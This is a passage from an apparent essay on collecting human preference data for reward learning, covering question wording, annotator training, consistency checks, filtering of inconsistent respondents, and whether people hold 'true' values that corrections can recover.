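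Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare paths either by counting points or by judging decisions. They showed people each path's score by the chosen standard, trained them to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. The question for counting points was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for judging decisions was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

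A version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place had a third standard, the result a player could expect given where the path ended. The question for this standard was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| What the researchers changed | Standard | People in the group | Answers closer to the standard? | Learner inferred better values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
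| | Decisions | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Points | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in another game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 10 | No change | Yes |
| Changed the question | Points | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Decisions | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changed the question, with random tunnels | Expected result | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
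| | Decisions | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the score worked best, but it requires the researcher to know people's values already. Among the practical methods, training moved people's answers the most, though it also tired them. The group that learned to judge decisions in one game and then switched to another found it harder to concentrate than the group that learned to count points, and their answers moved no closer to the standard.

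Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and sometimes unexpected. In the game with tunnels, asking about decisions did not consistently help the learner. Compared with using the control group's answers, it did better when it had plenty of data, and the same or worse when it had little. The question about where to start had a significant effect, but it moved people towards judging decisions, which was not its purpose.

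Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report in their summary of results that people trained to count points in the same game did so, but the learner then did worse. This contradicts the statement in their conclusion that all the training led the learner to infer better values. They attribute the worse result to a weakness in the points model, under which different values can explain the same choices. Closer agreement with a learner's assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee better results when those assumptions allow too many explanations for the same choices.

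Most of these groups were very small. The significance tests also counted each judgement separately, although judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than they look. For the last column, the researchers compared graphs by eye.

Unlike in a survey about values, the researchers in the game decided what everything was worth, so they could check that training changed how people answered and not what they were trying to say. If we trained people to treat every bird as equally important before asking about oil spills, their answers would become proportional to the number of birds at stake, but we couldn't tell whether we had corrected a misreport or taught them a new value.

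### Asking the same thing twice

Repeated questions can show which answers deserve less trust, though they cannot correct them. Benjamin and colleagues asked about each pair of aspects twice, with the two sides swapped. The sizes of the changes varied, so a different choice was not always a contradiction. About 2% of the questions were traps, in which one aspect improved and the other got worse. People could also mark a question as making no sense and give a reason, for example that an aspect did not apply to their life. This gives someone with no opinion an alternative to making one up.

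Of the 5,466 people who had given the main background information, 2,108 (39%) failed the quality checks. That is a lot of respondents to lose, and repeated questions also leave less room for new ones.

A strict check may also remove the wrong people. Suppose we repeat 10 choices and keep everyone who answers at least eight of them the same way both times.

| How the person answers each pair | Chance of repeating a choice | Chance of passing |
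|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option 95% of the time | 90.5% | 94% |
| Picks the better option 75% of the time | 62.5% | 21% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 5% |

The check removes nearly all the people who click at random, but also four-fifths of those with a real but mild preference. We could avoid this by repeating only questions with an obvious answer, but people who pass that check may still have no opinion on the difficult ones. Rewording a question instead of repeating it makes it harder for people to copy their earlier answer from memory, but they may reasonably answer differently because the wording has changed.

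Giving inconsistent people less weight, as the wellbeing study does, is less drastic than removing them, but it still gives more influence to people with clear-cut preferences. If inconsistent annotators judge more leniently, either method makes the combined judgment stricter.

The studies of inconsistency described here do not establish whether filtering produces better reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changes some majority verdicts, but the new verdicts could be better or worse. A fair test would be to train one reward model on filtered answers and another on the same number of unfiltered ones, then compare how well each predicts new choices by the whole population, including the kind of people the filter removes.

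### Whether there is a true value to recover

All these corrections assume that people have values that their answers express badly. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values exist. They cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. If someone is torn between two patients, a method that treats the hesitation as noise and calculates what they "really" prefer may remove the most informative part of the answer.

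Someone with the power to correct survey answers could abuse it to discard inconvenient ones. A company that disliked the public's low ratings of its product could announce that the public uses the scale too harshly. If people gave about the same value to saving birds from a small oil spill as from a large one, an oil company could argue that their answers are meaningless, and a campaign group could use the same answers to justify multiplying the value for the largest spill by a hundred.

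The best reply to the first objection is that using the answers uncorrected still relies on the assumption. Conitzer and colleagues explain that standard methods of training on human feedback already assume that people's answers reflect a true reward, apart from noise. Taking ratings of 2, 4 and 8 at face value also assumes a linear reporting function, usually without any evidence for it. It makes more sense to ask which assumption fits a particular set of answers.

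Researchers can partly test whether two question formats distort the same underlying value in different ways by correcting each format separately and checking whether the results move closer together. In Baron's interviews about health, some of the disagreement between ratings and trade-offs disappeared, but most of it remained. If no reasonable correction makes the formats agree, a learner has little basis for treating any single number as the person's value, and should keep several possibilities open or go back and ask the person.

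This reply does not prevent abuse, which depends on who chooses the correction and when. Researchers can commit to a method before they see whose answers it will change. They can estimate the correction from questions unrelated to the dispute, such as how dark a circle is, and publish the results with and without it. They can also show the corrected answer to the person who gave the original and let them reject it. This last step is possible in a survey of a few hundred people, but not for a developer with millions of anonymous labels, who cannot tell who gave them.
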